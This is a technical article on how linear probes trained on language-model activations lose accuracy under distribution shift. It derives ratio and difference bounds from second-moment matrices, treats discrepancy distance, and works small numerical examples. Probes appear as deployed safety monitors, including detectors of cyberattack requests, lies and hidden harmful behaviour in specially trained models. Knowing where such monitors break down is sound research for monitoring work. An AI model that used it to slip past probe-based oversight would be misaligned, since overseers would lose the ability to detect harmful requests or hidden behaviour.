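# Transferring linear probes across data distributions: covariance-based bounds and their limits

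## Linear probes, changes of data and second moments of features

A linear probe is a classifier or regressor that takes the internal activations of a neural network as its input. The network stays frozen while the probe learns one weight per activation, and an offset, from labelled examples. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at each layer, and AI companies now also use them to monitor language models in deployment. In both uses, the data a probe is applied to seldom match its training data. How much worse the probe then performs depends partly on how the activations differ between the two datasets, which can be measured without labels, and partly on how the labels relate to the activations, which requires labels to measure. Second moments, the averages of products of pairs of activations, summarise the part measurable without labels in a single matrix.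 Researchers can use that matrix to derive upper bounds on a probe's squared error on new data, but the bounds do not capture the part that depends on the labels.

### Activations and probes

A neural network processes its input layer by layer, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called activations. A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and each token has its own vector of activations, x, at every layer. The entries of x are called features. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta in which x has 8,192 entries. A linear probe has a weight vector w of the same length and an offset b, and it outputs the score w·x + b. For a text of many tokens, a common linear probe averages the scores of all the tokens, which gives the same result as scoring the average of their activations.

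Probes of this kind go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without affecting it. In ResNet-50, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block.

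One way to fit the weights is least squares, which codes the labels as numbers, say 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and picks the w and b that minimise the average of (w·x + b − y)² over the training examples. Another is logistic regression, which turns the score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and minimises the cross-entropy. This loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Both problems are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

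The difference of class means, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, requires no optimisation. Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this method to separate true from false statements in the Llama 2 models. They also used a corrected version, w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. The correction accounts for variation unrelated to the label, and with unlimited data and equal covariances in both classes it gives the same direction as logistic regression. But a covariance estimated on one dataset may not suit another, and Marks and Tegmark applied the correction only where the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. On other datasets they used the plain difference.

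### Why a probe ends up on unfamiliar data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model of comparable ability might double the cost of the service. A probe adds very little to the cost because it reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene.

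The attacks in the training set were short, under 10,000 tokens. But users can paste whole code repositories into a prompt, up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be anywhere in it. Training on such prompts multiplied the training cost by 22, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The team therefore looked for probes that they could train on short prompts and use on long ones. The plain linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

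Real examples of the behaviour a probe should catch can be scarce as well as expensive. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) imitated this scarcity by training probes on conversations generated by GPT-4o and testing them mostly on data from real people. The probes were trained to recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake, such as requests for medical advice. A change of format can also matter. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly when the statements appear inside a chat.

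In all these cases, the data change but the model stays the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studies the separate problem of moving a probe to a different model.

### Source, target and measures of error

Call the distribution that supplies the training examples the source, S, and the one on which the probe has to work the target, T. Leaving the offset aside for the moment, the expected squared error of a probe on either distribution is

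R(w) = E[(w·x − y)²],

where E stands for the average over that distribution. The weight vector with the lowest expected squared error is the best probe, w*, written w*_S on the source and w*_T on the target. It need not be a good one, since the labels may contain noise or depend on the features in a way that no linear score can reproduce. The excess error of a probe is its expected squared error minus that of the best probe on the same distribution, in other words the part of the error that better weights could remove.

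People who run monitors care more about classification. Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold, and it depends heavily on the class proportions. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a probe that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the class proportions. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and a lower value means that the probe tends to score negatives above positives. Ying and colleagues measured about 0.28 for one transferred probe. Anthropic reports values above 0.99 for probes that detect hidden harmful behaviour in specially trained models, although the probes were trained on yes and no answers to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous.

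AUROC doesn't change when a constant is added to every score or all scores are multiplied by the same positive number, so a high AUROC is weak evidence of how well a probe performs at any particular threshold. McKenzie and colleagues built probes somewhat more elaborate than linear ones, which reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets. At the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless cases, the best of these probes detected 43% of the high-stakes ones.

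### What can change between source and target

Here p(x) is the distribution of the features, p(y) is the class proportions, and p(y|x) is the labelling rule, the probability of each label given the features. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The move from short to long prompts would be pure covariate shift if any given activation vector were exactly as likely to come from an attack among long prompts as among short ones.

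The class proportions can also change while the distribution within each class stays the same. This is usually called prior probability shift or label shift. It is common in monitoring, where the training set may contain as many attacks as harmless prompts but real traffic contains very few attacks. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that the labelling rule can change under such a shift. When attacks become rarer, the same activation vector is less likely to come from an attack.

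Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule that goes beyond class proportions. A company may redefine what counts as misuse, or the correlation between a feature and the label may change from positive on the source to negative on the target. Marks and Tegmark measured something close to the second case. For statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", the log-probability that the largest Llama 2 model assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85. With the word "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model also assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that relied on how probable the text is would do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift, since no learning method can handle arbitrary changes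 in how labels depend on features.

### The second-moment matrix and the covariance

For a distribution with mean μ = E[x], define

M = E[x xᵀ] and C = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ].

The entry of M in row i and column j is the average of feature i times feature j. The covariance C is the same thing after one has subtracted each feature's mean. Multiplying out the product in C gives E[x xᵀ] − μμᵀ − μμᵀ + μμᵀ, and therefore

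M = C + μμᵀ.

The names cause some confusion. In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) calls M the covariance matrix even when the mean is not zero, and notes that this is a slight but common abuse of terminology.

A change in class proportions alone can nearly halve the covariance C while leaving the second moment M unchanged. Suppose a single feature averages +1 on attacks and −1 on harmless prompts, with variance 1 within each class. Its average square is 2 in both classes, so M is 2 whatever the proportions. In a balanced training set the mean is 0, so C is also 2. In traffic with 1% attacks the mean is −0.98, and C drops to 2 − 0.98² ≈ 1.04.

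M matters for probes because it gives the average size of any score. Take a direction u, that is, any vector of weights. Its score on x is u·x, and the square of that score is uᵀx xᵀu. Since u is fixed, averaging affects only the middle part, x xᵀ, whose average is M. Hence

E[(u·x)²] = uᵀMu.

One can compute the expected squared score of every probe from the averages of products of pairs of features, without labels and without going back to the data. By the identity for M and C, the expected squared score is the sum of uᵀCu, the variance of the score, and (u·μ)², the square of its mean. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, use the special case in which u is a unit eigenvector of M, so that the expected squared score is the corresponding eigenvalue.

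Excess error has the same form. Let u = w − w* be the difference between a probe and the best probe on the same distribution. The probe's error on an example is

w·x − y = u·x + (w*·x − y).

Squaring and averaging produces E[(u·x)²], the squared error of w*, and twice the average of (u·x)(w*·x − y). This last average is zero, because otherwise a small step from w* along u, or in the opposite direction, would lower the error, and w* would not be the best probe. What remains is

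R(w) − R(w*) = (w − w*)ᵀM(w − w*),

a formula that both Hsu and colleagues and Mourtada use. It holds without any assumption that the labels really are linear in the features. Labels enter only through the best probe itself, which equals M⁻¹E[yx] when M has an inverse.

The formulas above also apply to a probe with an offset b if the features are extended to x̃ = (x, 1) and the weights to w̃ = (w, b), because w̃·x̃ = w·x + b. The new second-moment matrix has M in its upper left corner, 1 in its lower right corner, and μ along the rest of the last row and column. Marks and Tegmark instead subtract each dataset's mean from its activations and fit probes without an offset.

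### A two-feature example

Suppose there are two features, both with mean zero on source and target, so that M and C coincide. On both distributions the label equals the first feature plus noise, which makes w* = (1, 0) the best probe in both places. The second feature is irrelevant to the label; one might think of it as a trace of how long the prompt is. It hardly varies on the source and varies a lot on the target:

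M_S = diag(1, 0.04) and M_T = diag(1, 1),

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and all others are zero. The standard deviation of the second feature thus rises from 0.2 to 1. Training has produced w = (1, 0.5), which is right about the first feature and gives the second a weight it should not have. The difference from the best probe is u = (0, 0.5), and the excess errors are

source: 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.01

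target: 0.5² × 1 = 0.25.

The weights are the same and so is the labelling rule, yet the excess error has grown 25-fold.

A mistake of 0.5 in the second weight is quite ordinary under the formulas for least squares on normally distributed features in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026). With 100 training examples and label noise of variance 1, the standard error is about 0.1 for the first weight and about 0.5 for the second, because the second feature varies much less. Testing the probe on more source examples would not reveal the mistake, because its total squared error there is 1.01, against 1 for the best probe. If the second feature did not vary on the source at all, no number of source examples would determine its weight. Directions with little variance are common in real activations. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimension of their data, roughly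 the number of directions that carry most of the variance, at fewer than 100 out of 8,192.

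## Two bounds on target error from second-moment matrices

In the two-feature example, one wrong weight added 0.01 to the error on the source and 0.25 on the target. Someone deploying a probe does not know which weights are wrong or by how much, so they need a bound on target error that covers every possible mistake. Second-moment matrices provide two such bounds. The ratio bound multiplies the source excess error by the largest factor by which a squared score can grow from source to target. The difference bound adds to the source excess error a term that depends on how far the probe's weights are from the best ones. Both bounds assume that the same probe is best on both distributions.

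### The ratio bound

Let w* be that single best probe, and let u = w − w* be the mistake in the weights. The formula for excess error then applies on both distributions with the same u:

source excess: uᵀM_S u

target excess: uᵀM_T u.

The labels now appear only through w*. The remaining question is how large uᵀM_T u can be for a known value of uᵀM_S u.

Suppose that M_S has an inverse. It then has a symmetric square root, M_S^(1/2), with the same eigenvectors and the square roots of the eigenvalues. Put v = M_S^(1/2) u, so that u = M_S^(−1/2) v. In terms of v the source excess is just ‖v‖², the squared length of v, and the target excess is vᵀAv, where

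A = M_S^(−1/2) M_T M_S^(−1/2).

Statisticians call this change of coordinates whitening. Afterwards the source has second moment 1 in every direction, so A records only how the target departs from it. For any symmetric matrix, vᵀAv is at most the largest eigenvalue times ‖v‖². Writing ρ for the largest eigenvalue of A gives

target excess ≤ ρ × source excess.

This ρ is the second-moment ratio. It is also the smallest number for which ρM_S − M_T has no negative eigenvalue, because that condition means uᵀM_T u ≤ ρ uᵀM_S u for every u.

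The factor ρ cannot be made smaller, because the two sides are equal when v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue ρ. In the original coordinates, the corresponding mistake u satisfies M_T u = ρM_S u. Similarly, the target excess is at least the smallest eigenvalue of A times the source excess.

In the two-feature example, M_S = diag(1, 0.04) and M_T = diag(1, 1), so A = diag(1, 25) and ρ = 25. The mistake u = (0, 0.5) lies along the second feature, so the bound of 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 equals the true target excess. A mistake of the same size in the first weight would have produced an excess of 0.25 on both distributions.

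Most mistakes fall between these cases. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) treats the case in which the two matrices share their eigenvectors, with eigenvalues s_i on the source and t_i on the target. The eigenvalues of A are then the ratios t_i/s_i. If the labels are linear in the features plus noise of variance σ², ordinary least squares on n source examples has an expected target excess of σ²/n times the sum of these ratios. In the example, with 100 training examples and noise of variance 1, the expected excess is 26/100 = 0.26 on the target and 2/100 = 0.02 on the source. The growth is 13-fold, the average of the ratios 1 and 25. This is smaller than ρ, which describes the worst mistake, because estimation noise spreads mistakes over all directions. In thousands of dimensions, with a few extreme ratios, the average may be far below ρ.

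Lei and colleagues derive the smallest worst-case excess that any estimator linear in the labels can guarantee. If the size of w* is unbounded, this excess equals the same sum times σ²/n, so the ratios are not specific to least squares. If w* is known to be small, their best estimator improves on this by shrinking the weights, most strongly in the directions where the target varies least, because errors there add little to the target error.

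### What the ratio bound assumes

The assumption of a single best probe is standard in the statistics of covariate shift. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes it the first assumption and writes the target excess with the uncentred matrix, as above. The paper's factors of ½ are not quite consistent between lines, but any common constant cancels in a ratio. The paper points out that the assumption holds if the average label is a linear function of the features. Covariate shift alone does not guarantee a single best probe, because a nonlinear labelling rule can have different best linear approximations on different data.

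The bound also applies to excess error, whereas testing a probe on held-out data measures total error. In the example, the total squared error on the source is 1.01, of which 1 is label noise. Multiplying this total by ρ gives 25.25, which is a valid limit on the excess of 0.25 but too loose to be useful. To get a useful limit, one has to estimate the error of the best source probe and subtract it before multiplying, which takes many source labels. The total error on the target is the excess plus the error of w* there, and unlabelled target data do not reveal the error of w*.

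Because ρ depends on the inverse of M_S, it can be very large or infinite when a feature barely varies on the source. Suppose the second feature in the example were constant at zero on the source and had variance 1 on the target. A weight error of (0, c) would produce no error on the source, however large c was, and an error of c² on the target. No finite multiple of 0 equals c², so ρ is infinite, as it should be, since no amount of source data can determine that weight. If the source variance were 0.0001 instead of zero, ρ would be 10,000, which is hardly more useful. A direction in which neither distribution varies is harmless and can be dropped before computing ρ. Real activations have many nearly flat directions, which ridge versions of the bound handle by adding a small constant to M_S.

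Both matrices must also treat the probe's offset the same way. If both include the constant feature for the offset, ρ is at least 1, because two probes that differ only in their offsets differ by the same amount on every example.

If the ratio of the target density to the source density is at most K for every activation vector, then the average of any squared score grows at most K-fold, so ρ ≤ K. The converse is false, because ρ can be small even when no finite K exists. Suppose one feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability on the source, while on the target it is 0 half the time and otherwise √2 or −√2. Its average square is 1 on both, so ρ = 1, although the two distributions have no value in common. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) divide bounds into those that add a measure of shift to the source error and those that multiply the source error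 by such a measure. The measures in the multiplicative group are based on density ratios. For linear probes with squared error, it is enough to bound ρ, which is a much weaker condition.

### Bounding the disagreement of two probes

Nothing in the matrix argument depends on w* being the best probe. Take any two weight vectors w and w′ and let u be their difference. The average squared difference between their scores is uᵀMu on either distribution, so

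target disagreement ≤ ρ × source disagreement.

This version needs no labels and no assumption about how the labels arise. The two probes might be trained on different halves of a training set, or one might come from logistic regression and the other from the difference of class means.

In the example, the probes (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have a squared disagreement of 0.04 on the source and 1 on the target. Their scores typically differ by 0.2 on the source, which a developer might well accept, but by 1 on the target, which is as much as the informative feature varies.

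The bound is of little practical use for two known probes, since anyone who can compute M_T can also compute their target disagreement, uᵀM_T u, exactly. But it covers every pair at once, including pairs with probes that nobody has trained yet or with an unknown member, such as the best probe w*. The ratio bound on excess error is the disagreement bound for w and w*, with the assumption of a single best probe used to convert disagreement into error.

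The disagreement between two probes also bounds the error of one if the other has already passed a test on labelled target data. The untested probe's root-mean-square error is at most the tested probe's plus the root-mean-square disagreement between them. Without such a test, agreement proves little, because two probes can agree everywhere and both be wrong.

### The difference bound

Instead of dividing the two excess errors, one can subtract them:

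target excess − source excess = uᵀ(M_T − M_S)u.

The matrix M_T − M_S is symmetric but may have negative eigenvalues, since the target can vary less than the source in some directions. Its spectral norm, ‖M_T − M_S‖, is the largest of its eigenvalues in absolute value. The change in excess error therefore cannot exceed this norm times the squared length of u, and

target excess ≤ source excess + ‖w − w*‖² ‖M_T − M_S‖.

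In the example, M_T − M_S = diag(0, 0.96), which has norm 0.96. The squared length of the mistake is 0.25, so the bound is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.25. This again equals the true value, because the mistake points in the direction where the two matrices differ most. If the eigenvalue largest in absolute value is negative, replacing the norm with the largest positive eigenvalue gives a smaller bound that is still valid.

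The difference bound still assumes one best probe, but it no longer requires M_S to be invertible. If a second feature is always zero on the source, ρ is infinite, but the norm of the difference is 1 and the difference bound is 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is again exact. However, using this bound requires some knowledge of the distance between w and w*, which can't be determined from any statistic of the features.

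*Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023) contains a similar result for linear denoisers, which reconstruct clean data from noisy inputs. Its Theorem 5 compares the errors of one trained linear map on two test sets that lie in the same subspace as the training data. The errors differ by at most a constant times the Frobenius norm of the difference between the test sets' uncentred second-moment matrices, plus terms that vanish as the dimensions grow. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of this difference, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm and can be much larger if the shift affects many directions.

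### When each bound is the tighter one

Both limits start from the source excess. The ratio bound adds (ρ − 1) times the source excess, and the difference bound adds ‖M_T − M_S‖ times ‖u‖². For ρ above 1, the ratio bound is therefore the tighter one when

source excess / ‖u‖² < ‖M_T − M_S‖ / (ρ − 1).

The left side is the source second moment along the direction of the mistake. It is small when the source activations hardly vary in that direction.

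In the example, the right side is 0.96/24 = 0.04 and the left side is at least 0.04, so the ratio bound is never tighter than the difference bound. It can be much looser. For a mistake of (0.5, 0.5), the source excess is 0.26 and the true target excess is 0.5. The difference bound is 0.74, while the ratio bound is 6.5 because it treats the whole source excess as if it lay along the second feature.

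The result reverses if the shift is a uniform increase in scale. Let M_T = 2M_S, with M_S as before. Then ρ = 2, and the ratio bound is exact for every mistake. The norm of M_T − M_S is 1, the second moment of the first feature. For the mistake (0, 0.5), the target excess is 0.02, but the difference bound gives 0.26 because it uses the size of the shift along the first feature, where the probe made no mistake.

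The difference bound also depends on the units of the features, whereas ρ stays the same under any invertible rescaling or mixing of the features, as long as the weights are converted accordingly. For example, multiplying the second feature by 5 turns M_S into the identity matrix, M_T into diag(1, 25), and the mistake (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.1). The difference bound on this mistake rises from 0.74 to 0.26 + 24 × 0.26 = 6.5, which equals the ratio bound. The two bounds agree because the features are now whitened, meaning that M_S is the identity. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of the mistake is the source excess, and the largest eigenvalue of the difference matrix is ρ − 1. The ratio bound is therefore the difference bound in whitened units, with the largest positive eigenvalue in place of the norm.

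For a language model with thousands of activations per layer, neither bound is reliably tighter. The directions in which the source varies least tend to determine ρ, because a small absolute change there is a large relative change. The directions with the largest activations tend to determine ‖M_T − M_S‖, because a small percentage change there is large in absolute terms. Least squares makes its largest weight errors where the source varies least, so the left side of the condition above tends to be small, but the right side also tends to be small when ρ is large. Given a limit on ‖w − w*‖, one can compute both bounds from the same two matrices and use the smaller.

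### The discrepancy distance

The usual way to deal with the unknown distance is to restrict the weights and assume the worst case. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced a measure of this kind, the discrepancy distance, for domain adaptation, the problem of learning from labelled source data a predictor that works on a target with few or no labels. For a class of predictors and a loss function, the discrepancy is the largest difference between source and target in the expected loss of one predictor measured against another. They show that it requires no labels, can be estimated from finite samples if the class is not too rich, and can be zero for two different distributions.

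For linear probes and squared loss it reduces to a spectral norm. Let the class contain all weight vectors of length at most 1. The expected loss of w against w′ is uᵀMu with u = w − w′. If w′ = −w, the difference u has length 2, and it can't be longer. Hence

discrepancy = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 2 of |uᵀ(M_T − M_S)u| = 4‖M_T − M_S‖.

The factor 4 is the square of the greatest possible length. *Private Domain Adaptation from a Public Source* (Bassily, Mohri and Suresh, 2022) proves the general version, in which weights of length at most Λ give 4Λ²‖M_T − M_S‖.

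*Learning GANs and Ensembles Using Discrepancy* (Adlam, Mohri and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula with a 2 in place of the 4 for weights of length at most 1. The paper correctly allows differences of length up to 2 earlier on. But its proof substitutes u = w − w′ and takes out a factor of 2, when it should take out 4 because the expression is quadratic in u. An example with one feature shows that 2 is too small. If the feature is always 0 on the source and always 1 on the target, the probes w = 1 and w′ = −1 have squared disagreement 0 on the source and 4 on the target, while the norm of M_T − M_S is 1. The mistake does no harm in that paper, which minimises the discrepancy to train image generators, because a constant factor does not move the minimum. In an error bound, it would make the limit half as large as it should be.

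Adlam and colleagues also prove the simplest theorem that links discrepancy to error. If the labelling rule belongs to the class, the target loss of any predictor in the class is at most its source loss plus the discrepancy. They prove this by using the labelling rule as one of the two predictors in the definition of discrepancy. The same argument works for probes with noisy labels if w* replaces the labelling rule and excess error replaces loss. The result is the difference bound with ‖w − w*‖ replaced by its largest possible value, 2Λ.

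That replacement can make the bound much too large. The probe (1, 0.5) in the example has a squared length of 1.25, so the class must allow Λ² = 1.25. The discrepancy is then 4 × 1.25 × 0.96 = 4.8, which is 20 times the actual rise in excess error, 0.24. It comes from two probes that no sensible training procedure would return. Both ignore the first feature, the only one related to the label, and give the second feature the largest weights allowed, with opposite signs.

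*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reduces this slack by fixing the classifier under test and varying only its opponent, over linear classifiers on a deep network's features. The bound assumes that the shift increases disagreement with the worst opponent at least as much as disagreement with the true labels. The paper argues that this is reasonable because nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail. Its bounds concern classification error, but the same idea can be applied to squared error in the example. With w fixed at (1, 0.5), the worst opponent raises the disagreement by about 2.51, roughly half of 4.8 but still ten times the true change.

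The discrepancy depends on the network that supplies the features as well as on the data. Adlam and colleagues compared images from five pre-trained generators with real photographs. Their comparison used linear functions of a network's activations, much as a set of probes would, and they repeated it with six sets of activations from five image-recognition networks. One generator's images were the farthest from the real photographs on three of the six sets, but the nearest on a set from a network called AmoebaNet. A small discrepancy at one layer of one model is therefore no evidence that the data are close at another layer or in another model.

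Mansour and colleagues used the discrepancy to improve training by weighting the source examples so that the source's weighted second-moment matrix is as close as possible to the target's. This matrix is linear in the weights, so the problem is convex and standard solvers can handle it. In one experiment with 16 features and several thousand points, the solver took about 15 seconds and the new weights improved ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Matching the matrices does not ensure good transfer if the best probe changes, as the two-dimensional version of that experiment shows. The source is centred on (√2, √2) and the target on (−√2, −√2), with equal covariances, so M_S = M_T and the discrepancy is zero for probes without an offset. Yet under the same nonlinear labelling rule, the best linear probe slopes downwards on the source and upwards on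 the target.

### From disagreement to total error

Theorem 8 of Mansour and colleagues allows the best probes to differ. In the notation used here, the target error of a probe w is at most the sum of four terms:

- the target error of the best target probe, w*_T
- the source disagreement between w and the best source probe, w*_S
- the discrepancy
- the disagreement between w*_S and w*_T.

The last term is the gap between the best probes, measured on source data in the printed theorem and on target data in the proof. Both versions are correct and differ only in the order of the steps. Redko and colleagues note that this bound contains a term that nobody can estimate without target labels.

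An earlier bound by Ben-David and colleagues includes errors relative to the true labels several times. In the extreme case where the class has only one predictor, and its source error is no larger than its target error, Theorem 8 gives the target error plus the discrepancy, while the earlier bound gives the discrepancy plus at least three times the source error. Neither bound is always smaller.

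The proof of Theorem 8 requires the loss to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two predictions is at most the sum of their losses against a third. Absolute error satisfies this, but squared error does not. For example, the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Theorem 8 therefore does not apply directly to the discrepancy that Mansour and colleagues compute for squared loss.

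The remedy is to work with root-mean-square error, which behaves like a distance and does satisfy the inequality. It gives

The RMS target error of w is at most the RMS target error of w*_T, plus the RMS target disagreement between w and w*_S, plus the RMS target disagreement between w*_S and w*_T.

The two bounds then apply to the square of the middle term, which is at most ρ times the source excess of w and also at most the source excess plus the discrepancy.

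This form still gives away more than it needs to. In the example the best probe has an RMS error of 1 and the middle term is 0.5, so the limit is 1.5, or 2.25 as a squared error, while the true squared error is 1.25. The loss arises because the triangle inequality allows for the possibility that the errors of w*_T and the mistake in w always push in the same direction. For squared error they cannot, since the errors of the best probe have zero average product with every linear score. Squared errors therefore add exactly, and it's enough to apply the triangle inequality to the excess:

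√(target excess) ≤ √(ρ × source excess) + RMS target disagreement of w*_S and w*_T.

When the two best probes coincide, the last term vanishes and the ratio bound returns, with the correct total of 1.25 in the example.

### Regularised training

One can use a training method that keeps the weights small instead of assuming a limit on them. Theorem 11 of Mansour and colleagues covers methods that minimise the average loss plus λ times the squared length of the weights. It compares the probe w trained on the source with the probe w′ that the same method would produce from labelled target data. The theorem assumes that the target's labelling rule belongs to the class and that the source labels follow the same rule.

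For linear probes the core of the proof is short. Because of the penalty, each training objective rises by at least λ‖w − w′‖² when one replaces its own minimiser with the other probe. Adding the two increases cancels the penalties and leaves only differences between source loss and target loss, one for w and one for w′. Neither can exceed the discrepancy in absolute value. Therefore 2λ‖w − w′‖² is at most twice the discrepancy, and

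‖w − w′‖² ≤ discrepancy / λ.

If all activation vectors have length at most κ, the two probes' scores on any example differ by at most κ√(discrepancy/λ). For squared loss, with scores and labels between −B and B, the losses differ by at most 4B times that bound. Both bounds hold for every example, which makes them stronger than the bounds on expected error. Another theorem adds a term for source labels that deviate from the target's rule.

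But the guarantee is informative only if the penalty λ is large. Two probes of length at most Λ are never more than 2Λ apart, and since the discrepancy is 4Λ²‖M_T − M_S‖, the theorem improves on that trivial limit only when λ exceeds ‖M_T − M_S‖. In the example, λ would have to be above 0.96, which would shrink the weight on the informative feature from 1 to about 0.51 even with unlimited data. The two regularised probes would actually be identical in this example, because the informative feature has the same second moment on both distributions and the other feature receives no weight.

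### Related bounds in interpretability research

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a closely related bound for methods that describe activations with a dictionary of directions. The bound limits how far the subspace that carries the most activation energy can rotate when the data change. The proof starts from the same matrix, M_T − M_S, without subtracting means. The distance between the old and new subspaces is at most twice the Frobenius norm of that matrix divided by the eigengap, which is the difference between the smallest source eigenvalue inside the subspace and the largest one outside. When the eigengap is small, even a slight shift can replace some of the leading directions. The bound contains no probe weights, so it does not limit a probe's error.

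*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which transfers probes from one model to another, first bounds the mismatch between the two models' coordinates for a shared family of concepts. The error in a transferred probe's scores is then at most that mismatch times the length of the probe's weight vector. The difference bound has a similar factor, the squared length of the mistake in the weights. According to the paper, near-duplicate probe directions also amplify small mismatches. Nearly flat source directions have a comparable effect on ρ.

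*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the classification version of the discrepancy with observed errors. A concept bottleneck model predicts through human-readable concepts, and in the post-hoc kind, a predictor infers those concepts from the activations of an existing network. Often only a separate, auxiliary dataset has concept labels, so the predictor has to work under covariate shift. To approximate the discrepancy, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell source activations from target activations. If this classifier errs on a fraction ε of examples, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 2 when they separate perfectly.

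The estimates correlated with the concept predictor's actual errors at more than 0.9, and the dataset chosen to be furthest from the training distribution consistently had both the highest divergence and the highest error. This is good evidence that the measure can rank shifts by severity, but it doesn't test the bound's numerical value, because a bound 20 times too large could produce the same correlation.

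## Uncentred or centred: matching the matrix to the measure of error

Both bounds use the uncentred matrix M, but many analyses of activations subtract the mean first and use the covariance C. The results differ when the mean activation differs between source and target. Adding a constant to every score changes squared error and decisions at a fixed threshold, so they depend on M. It does not change AUROC within the target, which depends only on centred quantities.

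### A shift in the mean

Suppose one of a probe's features has nothing to do with the label. It might be a trace of how a prompt is formatted. It varies independently of the other features and has variance 1 on both distributions, but its mean is 0 on the source and 10 on the target. Its best weight is 0, and training has given it 0.1. All the other weights and the offset are right. The variance of the feature is the same on both sides, while its second moment rises from 1 to 1 + 10² = 101. The excess errors are

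source: 0.1² × 1 = 0.01

target: 0.1² × 101 = 1.01.

Anyone who put covariances into the ratio bound would get a factor of 1 and expect an excess of 0.01 on the target.

The wrong weight adds a constant 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the target scores on average, and the square of this constant accounts for 1.00 of the 1.01. The other 0.01 comes from variation around the average. The constant raises positives and negatives equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. The variation has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it mostly reorders examples whose scores were already close. But the constant does a lot of harm at a fixed threshold. If the best probe's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold is 0, the probe with the wrong weight classifies about 34% of target examples differently from the best probe. Without the constant, the figure would be about 3%.

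The same split holds in general. Let u be the mistake in the weights and β the mistake in the offset. The excess error is the average of (u·x + β)², which equals

uᵀCu + (u·μ + β)².

The covariance determines the first term, and the mean affects only the second. Choosing a new offset on the target so that β = −u·μ_T removes the second term. The covariance is therefore the right matrix for squared error when the probe gets a new offset, and the uncentred matrix is right when it keeps the old one.

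AUROC is the probability that a random positive example x⁺ scores higher than a random negative one x⁻, meaning that w·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. Adding the same vector to all target activations leaves this difference unchanged, so it doesn't affect AUROC. If each class's scores are Gaussian, AUROC depends only on the distance between the class means and the spread within each class. The overall covariance C combines these two quantities according to the class proportions, so a change in the proportions can change C without changing AUROC.

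The cancellation also requires every example to have the same offset. A target that mixes several topics or formats may have a different offset for each, which lowers AUROC. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, measured this effect with fourteen vision-language models that judge whether a scene is safe for what a user asks. Their score is the model's log-odds of answering "unsafe", not a probe's output, but thresholds and rankings work the same way. One benchmark has 250 queries, each with three safe and three unsafe images. Subtracting each query's mean score raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.834. With the images shuffled between queries, the same subtraction gave only 0.765, so most of the gain came from query-specific offsets.

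### Two kinds of centring

Subtracting one fixed vector from both source and target activations is harmless. If the vector is c, adding w·c to the probe's offset gives exactly the same scores as before. It is convenient to choose the source mean. The source second-moment matrix then becomes C_S, and the target's becomes

C_T + δδᵀ, where δ = μ_T − μ_S.

For a probe with an offset, the means of the two distributions affect the error only through their difference δ.

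By contrast, subtracting each distribution's own mean removes δ. The resulting matrices apply only to a probe whose offset has been adjusted to the target, not to one deployed unchanged. In the example above, the ratio ρ is about 102 when the offset is included as a constant feature and 1 when the matrices are centred.

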